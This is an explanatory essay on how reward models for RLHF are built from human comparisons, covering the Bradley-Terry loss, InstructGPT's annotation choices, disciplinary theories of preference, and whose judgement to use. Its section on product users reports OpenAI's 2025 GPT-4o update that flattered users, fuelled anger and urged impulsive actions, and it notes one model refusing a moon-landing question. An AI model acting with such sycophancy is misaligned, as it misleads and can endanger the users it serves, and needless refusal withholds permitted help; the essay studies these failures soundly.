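# How annotators, task design and stakeholder choices shape reward models

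## How human comparisons become a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer to it and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, like the clarity of an explanation or the kindness of a reply to an upset person. The scores are based on the choices of annotators, who may be paid workers, expert contractors or volunteers. Annotators read two or more AI answers to the same prompt and record which they think is better. Developers fit the reward model to these records, known as preference data, and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

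Developers ask for comparisons largely because choosing is easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, the researcher Nathan Lambert shows two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most people could answer, even if they could not write either poem, and there is no answer key to check against.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained only to continue a text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Later recipes mostly build on this method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

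The reward model's training set held about 33,000 prompts, and for each one an annotator ranked between four and nine candidate answers. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare and a ranking of nine gives 36, but pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it matched its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The team therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

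The team built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had already been through the imitation stage. They removed its final layer, which normally produces the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. The language model that developers turn into a reward model in this way is called its base model.

Annotators took no part in the last stage. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because heavy optimisation against an imperfect score tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good. Annotators later preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

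### From choices to scores

To get from "this one is better" to a number, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set a zero point by shifting their scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged 0.

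The assumption implies that if annotators choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, they choose A over C exactly 90% of the time. Real annotators may choose A over C more or less often than that.

Training consists of adjusting the reward model's parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly its scores fit the recorded choices. For each pair the loss is

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

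where log is the natural logarithm. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2 it falls to 0.13, and if the chosen answer is behind by 2 it rises to 2.13. (Readers who look up the formula should watch the order of the scores. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, print it the other way round, which would train a reward model to favour whatever the annotators rejected. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, has it right.)

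Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, and 75 choose A. Writing d for the score gap r_A − r_B, the total loss is

75 × log(1 + e^(−d)) + 25 × log(1 + e^d)

The loss is smallest when the predicted chance of choosing A equals the observed share, 0.75, which requires a gap of d = ln(75/25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. A split of 90 to 10 gives 2.20, and a split of 50 to 50 gives 0. If all 100 choose A, no finite gap minimizes the loss, because it keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Lambert reports that developers commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Stopping early also keeps such gaps finite.

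Real datasets seldom contain 100 judgements on one pair. The reward model applies the same parameters to every pair, so the gap it assigns to one pair reflects choices on many similar pairs. The same arithmetic applies, but to a less precisely defined group, such as the annotators who judged pairs of this kind, rather than those who judged this pair.

### What a gap of zero hides

Suppose a user asks whether she should tell her religious parents that she has left their faith. Answer A urges her to tell them soon, and answer B advises her to wait. Of 100 annotators, fifty would choose A every time they were asked, and the other fifty would always choose B. Suppose the same annotators also compare the two goldfish poems, find them equally good and pick at random, and each poem gets fifty votes.

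In both cases, the fitted gap is ln(50/50) = 0 and the total loss is 69.3. Nobody could tell from the score alone which situation produced it.

A gap of 0 is a fair summary for the poems but a poor one for the question about the parents, because either answer would seem wrong to half of the annotators. The language model must still produce an answer, and because the opposing preferences cancel out, other factors will determine which one it gives. These might include the starting model's existing tendencies or an incidental feature, such as length, that raises the score. Uneven splits are ambiguous too. A gap of 1.10 could mean that everyone leans mildly towards A, or that 75 annotators firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B.

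More annotators would not help, since a million people divided the same way also yield 0. Developers often discard the information that would help. If the same people judged the same pair twice, those with firm preferences would repeat their choices, while indifferent annotators would often switch. A "tie" button would also separate the two groups. Anthropic's early RLHF interface asked annotators to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert the team still reduced each answer to "chosen" or "rejected" for training. Developers also commonly train one reward model on everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. This pooling behaves much like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its total share of wins against the others.

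In OpenAI's project, two annotators chose the same answer on 72.6% of comparisons, a figure known as the agreement rate. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for so complex a task, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. But the agreement rate is an average, so different patterns of disagreement can produce the same figure. A rate of 72.6% would arise if annotators split 84 to 16 on every comparison, or if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest.

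A reward model that always predicted the majority view would match an individual annotator's choice 84% of the time in the first case but only 73% in the second. The OpenAI team measured how often its reward models matched individual choices by dividing the annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. These results are close to the best possible accuracy in the second case, but well below it in the first.

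### The decisions inside the data

The mathematics is the same regardless of who makes the choices or under what circumstances. A reward model's particular preferences come from people's earlier decisions about the data and from the base model's own biases. InstructGPT is a useful example because OpenAI documented so many of these decisions.

Building a reward model requires deciding whose judgement counts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to select annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model reflects "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and the researchers. A second set of annotators, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as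 the original annotators. Since both sets came from the same vendors, this is only weak evidence about other people's preferences.

Somebody also decides the annotators' working conditions. According to Lambert, a contract for preference data can cost around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw away much of the early material. Lambert and colleagues raise as open questions whether labelling example after example shifts an annotator's preferences, and whether choices made at work carry over to the people who will use the product.

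Annotators also receive written guidelines on what counts as a better answer. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data when it conflicted with other aims. For the final evaluation, it told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the team really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on a different ranking of values from the one used to judge the outcome. It is also unclear how much guidelines affect annotators' choices. Lambert and colleagues also ask whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

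Developers have to design the comparisons. OpenAI's prompts were over 96% English, and most came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Annotators therefore had to guess what the writer had wanted, and could skip a prompt if the task was too unclear. The answers they compared came from OpenAI's own models. A chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, as Lambert points out, and all the answers may be wrong.

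Finally, somebody decides how to combine the choices. Lambert and colleagues warn that averaging across groups can obscure distinct clusters of beliefs, especially those of underrepresented groups. The parents example above is a case of this.

What a reward model rewards can plausibly depend on who judges the answers, the conditions they work under, the guidelines they follow, which answers they judge, and how developers combine their judgements. Showing that one of these decisions changes the labels doesn't establish that it changes the reward model. Experiments that train a reward model each way and compare the results provide stronger evidence. A shift in one group's choices may disappear when developers pool them with thousands of others, but a small, consistent shift may persist and grow once a language model is trained against the reward model's score.

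### Where human comparisons still enter training

Human comparisons were central to the process in 2022, but by 2026 they shared that role with several cheaper or more exact signals. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or run a set of tests, and developers reward the language model directly for passing. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that popularised this approach, still had a final training stage that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a Scale AI product head who puts reinforcement learning at more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures come from a vendor describing its own business, and the work is mostly building simulated tasks,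 so they are weak evidence about the volume of human comparisons.

Where no program can check the answer, AI models now do much of the labelling that people used to do, usually by following written principles. This practice, called AI feedback, gives authority to whoever wrote the principles. Lambert says a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that AI feedback performs comparably to human feedback on many tests, and some of the work he reviews gets the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

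Leading companies still buy human judgements, and Lambert says they see them as a competitive advantage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials used after the model's initial training. Nvidia has combined human comparisons from Scale AI with AI feedback. The exact balance between human and AI data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. Lambert explains the use of both with a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but systematically biased. However, he also warns that human annotators' choices can pass a preference for flattery and long answers on to the model, which is in tension with his claim that human data has little bias.

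The newest approach uses written rubrics, which break the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model checks each criterion and combines the results into a single score. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that it also makes training depend heavily on the quality of the model doing the checking. People often write the criteria, but some methods learn them from comparisons. *C2* (2026) derives its rubrics only from records of which of two answers was preferred. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it, rewarding them when the resulting scores rank the two answers in the same order as the preference data. In systems like these, annotators' choices still set the target if the comparisons came from people, but public preference datasets can also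 consist of AI judgements, as the widely used UltraFeedback does.

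## What different disciplines mean by a preference

When an annotator picks one of two answers, developers record the choice as a preference. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and control engineers would each describe that choice differently and want different data collected alongside it. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF borrowed from several such fields without settling their disagreements, and that it conflates costs, rewards and preferences.

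In engineering, a cost is a quantity that a designer defines and tries to minimize, such as the energy a motor uses. Computer scientists took the term "reward" from research on animal learning and use it for the number a learning program is designed to maximize. A preference is a person's judgement that one thing is better than another. Multiplying a cost by −1 gives a reward, but to turn preferences into a reward, developers need an assumption about how people choose, such as the Bradley-Terry model, and a reason to think the resulting number is worth maximizing.

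Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of a numerical score for preferences to *The Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662 that advised readers to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. Jeremy Bentham later proposed weighing all pleasures and pains on one scale, and Frank Ramsey worked out how to put numbers on a person's beliefs and desires together. The algorithms come from separate work in the 1950s, when Richard Bellman developed equations for controlling a system over time. RLHF combines the two by deriving a score from people's choices and maximizing it with methods designed for objectives that engineers specify.

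The authors distinguish assumptions, which theorists state openly, from presumptions, which are habits of practice that usually go unstated. The assumptions are that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that a best solution exists. Three of the presumptions bear directly on preference data:

- Pairwise choices are a suitable basis for human values.
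- One model can represent many people's preferences.
- The only preferences in the model come from the data collected to train it.

The boundary between disciplines isn't always sharp. Some economists treat it as an explicit assumption that different people's preferences can be added up, and they debate it, while RLHF developers mostly add them up without debating whether they can.

### Economics: reading preferences from choices

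Nineteenth-century economists thought people chose whatever gave them the most pleasure. Nobody could measure pleasure, so Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should use only how people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. According to *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far. Preference data fits his proposal well, though. A data collector who took the proposal literally would record choices, vary the options, check the choices for consistency and never ask for reasons.

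Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that choosing something is different from preferring it. For example, an annotator may find a sarcastic answer funnier but choose the polite one because the guidelines ask for politeness, so her choice is better evidence of the guidelines than of her taste. In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he criticized economists for expecting a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize what they think should be done and describe what they actually do. People can easily read a reward model's score in the same four ways.

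Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms. Suppose an annotator likes short answers but avoids the shortest one on offer because she thinks it will look careless to a customer. Given answers of 200 and 400 words, she picks 400. If a 100-word answer is added, she picks 200. From her clicks alone, she seems to have reversed her preference between the 200-word and 400-word answers, but she followed the same rule both times. A data collector who followed Sen would ask for her reasons before discarding her work as unreliable.

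### The conditions for a single score

The usual justification for a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among gambles, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If a person's preferences meet four conditions, it is possible to give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The conditions are:

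- **Completeness:** the person can rank any two options, or judge them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- **Continuity:** preferences vary smoothly with probabilities, so if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

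Lambert says "essentially none" of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions. But not all of these features violate the conditions. Circular preferences break transitivity, but someone whose views drift over a month could meet all four conditions on any given day, and someone who cares about many qualities can still trade them off consistently.

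Completeness is more doubtful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose a user asks for advice on this choice, and an annotator must compare two answers, one recommending each option. She may be unable to rank them, yet not consider them equally good. If she did consider them equally good, she should prefer a slightly better-written version of either one to the other answer, but she might still be unable to choose. If the interface has only two buttons, she has to pick an answer anyway, and her preferences then look complete in the data.

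When an annotator can't rank two responses, the remedy depends on the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of gap in a ranking: those that more knowledge or reflection would close in only one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing would close. More time or a reference book helps if she lacks knowledge. If nothing would close the gap, the accurate record is "cannot compare", which is different from a tie.

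Annotators compare answers and never gambles, so their clicks cannot show whether their preferences satisfy continuity and independence. Reinforcement learning still treats the scores as utilities, because it maximizes the average score of the answers a language model might give. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators choose a clean answer over a copy with a typo, and 95 of 100 choose an answer with the right drug dose over one with a dangerous dose. If the two comparisons are fitted separately, both score gaps are ln(95/5), or 2.94. A change that removed two typos and introduced one dangerous dose would therefore raise the total score, even though no annotator agreed to that trade. The gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much the difference matters to them. Taking the theorem seriously would mean also asking annotators what risks they would accept.

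### When choices run in a circle

Suppose an annotator chooses answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, and would make the same choices every time. Her three choices contribute a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) + log(1 + e^(−(r_B − r_C))) + log(1 + e^(−(r_C − r_A)))

The three gaps in the brackets add up to 0, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The function log(1 + e^(−d)) curves upwards, so the total loss is lowest when every gap is 0. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score, with a loss of 3 × log 2, or 2.08. Scores that match two of her choices fit worse. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C give losses of 0.31, 0.31 and 2.13, a total of 2.75.

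Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model trained on her choices gives all three options equal scores, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice on every pair. If she judged each pair 100 times and made the same choice every time, her 300 choices would produce the same scores as 300 choices split evenly on every pair.

She need not be confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes someone comparing boxes of coloured Christmas ornaments, where a different colour decides each comparison. The same thing could happen with three answers that differ in accuracy, clarity and warmth. Suppose she notices a difference only when it is at least two points:

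| | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

An annotator comparing A and B notices only accuracy and prefers A. Between B and C she notices only clarity and prefers B, and between C and A she notices only warmth and prefers C.

If the three qualities matter equally, the answers have equal totals, so equal scores are a fair summary. But A would best serve a user asking about a medicine, while someone recently bereaved might prefer C. Separate ratings for each quality would let a developer tell these cases apart. A model that took two answers as input and predicted which one the annotator would prefer could represent this circular preference, but it would not settle which answer the language model should give, because the annotator would prefer another answer to any of the three.

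The usual ways of collecting data hide such circles, so we don't know how common they are. InstructGPT's annotators ranked their answers in a list, and a ranked list cannot contain a circle. A dataset with only one pair of answers per prompt can't reveal one either. To look for circles, a collector would have to show the same annotator all three pairs separately, preferably some time apart.

### Psychology: preferences made on the spot

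The economic theories above mostly treat a preference as something a person already has before being asked about it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence against this in experiments from the early 1970s. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a fixed ranking, they should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. Psychologists concluded that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them, using whatever the question brings to mind.

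Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on this tradition to model how people decide. A person first evaluates the options on separate concepts, such as honesty or humour, then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as possible, and finally chooses. The weights depend on the context, and some options may stay unranked. Preference data records only the choice, so if two annotators chose differently, a developer can't tell whether they disagreed about how honest an answer was or about how much honesty mattered.

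On this view, people collecting preferences should treat the wording of the question as part of the measurement and record it. They could ask some annotators to choose between answers and others to rate each answer separately, which would show whether the ranking of the answers depends on the method, as surveys suggest it might. They could also ask annotators for their reasons, or for a rating on each concept, to recover some of the information that the final choice leaves out.

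How much this matters probably depends on the prompt. Most people who check a sum will reach the same verdict however the question is worded, but someone judging whether a condolence message is too formal may have had no view until asked. Constructed preferences can still be useful training data, but they are weaker evidence of what the same person would choose as a user, when nobody has asked them to compare anything.

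### Sociology: where tastes come from

Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist, argued in *Distinction* (1979) that people's tastes depend on their social position. In French surveys from the 1960s, people's favourite music varied with their class and education. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed most to groups such as university teachers, and *The Blue Danube* was more popular with manual workers. Bourdieu thought people learn such tastes early and experience them as natural, and that educated people's tastes are mistaken for good taste in general.

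An annotator who marks an answer as "well written" may be reporting what her schooling taught her to admire. If most annotators are graduates who like measured, carefully qualified prose, a reward model could learn to score that style as quality. Bourdieu's work makes this plausible but does not show that it happens. Data collectors could test it by recording annotators' education, occupation and background, then comparing how people in different social positions judge the same answers.

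Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between following a social norm because it is convenient and following it because one believes in it, as a feminist might uphold a norm of equality. Two annotators might both choose the answer with gender-neutral wording, one to satisfy her supervisor and the other out of conviction. Their recorded choices would be identical, but only the second annotator would be likely to make the same choice outside work.

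People also have preferences about their own preferences. The economist Albert Hirschman raised this complication in *Against Parsimony* (1984), which argued that economists had oversimplified human motives. A novelist might enjoy flattering comments on her drafts but wish she didn't. She would pick the flattering answer if asked which of two she likes more, but the frank one if asked which kind she wants an assistant to give her. Lambert and colleagues report that a minority of economists consider preferences prohibitively hard to measure for reasons like this. In the novelist's case, a collector can easily measure both preferences by asking both questions, but more data won't settle which answer to train on.

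### Control engineering: a fixed target

An engineer programming a robot arm might have it minimize the squared distance between the hand and a target, plus a penalty for energy use. The same movement always gets the same score, and the engineer can often calculate the best movement, or at least how far the arm is from it. Reinforcement learning inherited its mathematical guarantees from problems like this, which have stable rules and a known objective.

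Lambert and colleagues point out that most cost and reward functions can be used to identify an explicit best behaviour, but models of human preferences cannot. For example, nobody can calculate the best possible reply to an upset person. The reward model will still give some reply the highest score, but that score may result from a mistake in the model.

A control engineer would probably treat annotators as sensors. She would repeat some comparisons to estimate the noise, insert the same reference pairs every week to detect drift, and state which kinds of prompt the data covered. These practices are useful even without a definite optimum. However, engineers can calibrate a thermometer against a known temperature, and there is no known correct value for the tone of a condolence message, so repeated pairs can show that an annotator is consistent but not that her judgments are right.

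### Testing the presumptions

Every reward model starts from a base model, so both the base model and the collected data shape it. Researchers have found values in reward models that they trace to the base model. Training on the comparisons changes those values but does not necessarily replace them.

The idea that one model can represent many people has better support, within limits. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of new annotators almost as well as those of annotators whose labels they were trained on, so people from similar backgrounds who follow the same guidelines can evidently share a model for ordinary prompts. The example of the religious parents shows where a shared model fails.

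Theory only partly supports combining people's preferences into one utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if every individual and the collective decision-maker meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and the decision-maker prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that comparing utilities between people needs a separate moral justification. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits methods that use only rankings. In pooled data, the weights often depend on how much work each annotator happened to be scheduled for, since an annotator who judges 5,000 pairs has fifty times as many votes as one who judges 100.

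Whether pairwise choices can represent values depends on the question the annotators answered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that annotators usually judge whether something is good of its kind, such as how well an answer follows an instruction, rather than what would be best overall. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Their answers are reasonable evidence about enjoyment, but a developer can't tell from them whether the model ought to produce the stories once legal and moral considerations are taken into account.

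### Going beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, because people derive their preferences from values and reasons, change them over time, and form some of them under oppressive conditions. They want developers to aim instead at standards suited to a system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant would, for instance, help someone understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best.

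They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, although developers describe it differently. When annotators judge answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, their choices are evidence about how those standards apply. Someone collecting preference data who accepted this view would name the standard in each question and choose annotators who can apply it. For judgements of harm, they suggest choosing the people whom the harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

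Under the proposal, annotators would still disagree, but about how to apply the standard. People who agree that an assistant should be "respectful" may disagree about whether a blunt answer to the question about the parents is respectful, and their backgrounds would influence how they interpret the word. If the standard is named, a developer at least knows what the annotators were disagreeing about.

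Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks where people readily trade one quality against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. They object mainly to single scores for general assistants that people use across many parts of their lives, as many now use chatbots.

Developers can reply that a proxy can be useful without being a theory of value. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that RLHF in practice aims to maximize performance on particular skills rather than to match particular values. Lambert and colleagues chose the term "reward model" for a similar reason, because it describes a target for optimization without implying that the model represents human values accurately. RLHF has done well at improving performance, as InstructGPT showed, and developers did not first have to settle what a preference is.

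The reply works best where developers can check the result another way, such as by testing whether users complete their tasks or whether a summary contains errors. Without an independent check, developers often judge success by collecting more comparisons from people like the original annotators, so a bias they share would go unnoticed. There may be no independent check for the question about the religious parents. A developer who relies on the proxy there is trusting the annotators' judgement and needs a reason for having chosen those annotators.

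## Choosing whose judgement the reward model should represent

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called reward modelling "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and to the legal or social framework, provided developers can collect enough feedback. They considered only one AI system serving one user. They set aside whose preferences to use and how to trade off different users' preferences, though they granted that both questions were important.

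A developer serving millions of users has to choose who supplies the comparisons and how many each group supplies. Suppose a developer buys 900 comparisons from annotators in California and 100 from annotators in Kenya, all on the same kind of question, and the Californians always choose answer A while the Kenyans always choose answer B. The reward model fits this data best when it scores A above B by ln(900/100), or 2.20. Counting each Kenyan choice three times halves the gap to 1.10, and counting it nine times brings it to 0. The model can be fitted with any of these weights, so the developer has to choose one, even if the choice is to count every comparison equally.

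### The people behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues describe three groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the guidelines and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The prompts from OpenAI's customers determined which situations the annotators judged. The team used at most 200 prompts from each customer account, which limited the influence of heavy users. However, the customers came disproportionately from the company's own networks, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its employees.

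Customers and the people who use their products may also want different things. A company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Annotators couldn't see where an answer would appear, so they couldn't correct for this difference.

The team did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They noted that end users and the wider population also have a stake, and concluded that no model could match everyone's preferences. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by a single annotator, so they often couldn't tell whether others would have disagreed. They also doubted that the average annotator's preference is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. Someone would then have to decide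 which texts qualify and how much extra weight is fair.

Developers can use four sources of judgement, including contracted annotators, and often combine them. The prices below for annotators and AI feedback are Lambert's estimates.

| Source | Procedure | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted annotators | Compare answers under the developer's guidelines | A dollar or more per comparison | A small group stands in for everyone |
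| Product users | Rate answers while using the product | Very little per rating | Users sometimes reward flattery |
| Consulted publics | Vote on principles or discuss examples, which staff turn into rules | Participants' fees and a lot of staff time | Staff frame the questions and can reject the results |
| Written principles | An AI model compares answers according to a text | Less than a cent per comparison | The model may misread the text or apply it unevenly |

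### Product users

Users know what they wanted from an answer, while annotators have to guess, and users can rate answers as they use the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where users' approval misled the company. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

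The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison of versions trained with and without the clicks, so the clicks are one suspected cause among several.

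For example, suppose a developer adds a score based on clicks to the main reward model's score. The main reward model gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the click score gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the click score has half weight, the frank answer totals 1.10 and the flattering one 0.85. At full weight, the totals are 1.2 and 1.3, so the language model learns to flatter even though the main reward model still scores the frank answer higher.

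Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update before launch. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches on the basis of qualitative evidence even when user tests look good, which in effect gave its own staff more authority to overrule users' approval.

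Ryan Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT team, went further in remarks reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could accommodate both views by using thumbs-down ratings to find failures without rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, though some users will also give a thumbs-down to correct answers they didn't want to hear.

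Better measurement of users' satisfaction would still leave out other people affected by the answers. A user who asks for help humiliating a colleague may be delighted with the answer, but the colleague does not rate it. Participants at SCAI, a 2023 AI conference in Singapore, made the general point that users can have malicious intentions and people can have abhorrent values.

### Written principles

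Constitutional AI is a form of AI feedback developed at Anthropic, in which an AI model compares answers by following a constitution, a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Developers can still use human annotators for part of the training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used human comparisons to train for helpfulness and a constitution to train for harmlessness.

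*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is more transparent than crowdworkers' choices, because anyone can read it and dispute it. This is an advantage, since nobody outside OpenAI can look up what its 40 contractors thought a respectful answer to a religious question would be. But a reader of the constitution still doesn't know how the AI model will apply it. When *C3AI* (2025) appeared, researchers had not yet studied how closely a trained model follows any specific principle in its constitution. Principles also conflict, as when an honest answer may not be the most respectful one, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

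Someone also has to write the text. Anthropic's staff drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice on trust and safety, and principles proposed by other organisations. Many developers also ask annotators to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, three criteria that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021. The researchers defended the list as simple and memorable, and said it seemed to cover most of "what we want from an aligned AI". *Desired behaviors* calls this circular because the developers justified their definition of a good AI system by what they themselves wanted from one.

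### A constitution written by the public

Huang and colleagues tested whether members of the public could write the principles instead. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company did not track it. They also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had caused data problems in a pilot.

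The participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, and merged or removed unsuitable statements, which left 275. They removed some statements because of the method's limits. For instance, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution cannot give a model that ability.

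Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off at 0.723, so every statement that passed had at least 72% support in each group. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57 and fails, even though most participants support it.

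About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. The models also differed in harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant, but it is unclear which did better because the researchers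 label the scale as harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another.

On political questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to take sides, as its constitution encouraged. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which is different from one that shares their views, so a reward model trained on their own political choices might have pleased them less.

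Of the public exercises described here, this one gives the best evidence that the choice of whose judgement to use affects the result, because the team trained a model on the public's principles. However, they tested the finished language models rather than the scores used to train them, and did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

### Focus groups with marginalised communities

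A representative sample contains few members of any small community. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) instead recruited 44 people from four groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each person received $150 for completing a survey and joining one of eight 90-minute discussions, which came to about $6,600 in total. Moderators and outside experts also had to be paid, so participant fees understate the cost of this kind of work.

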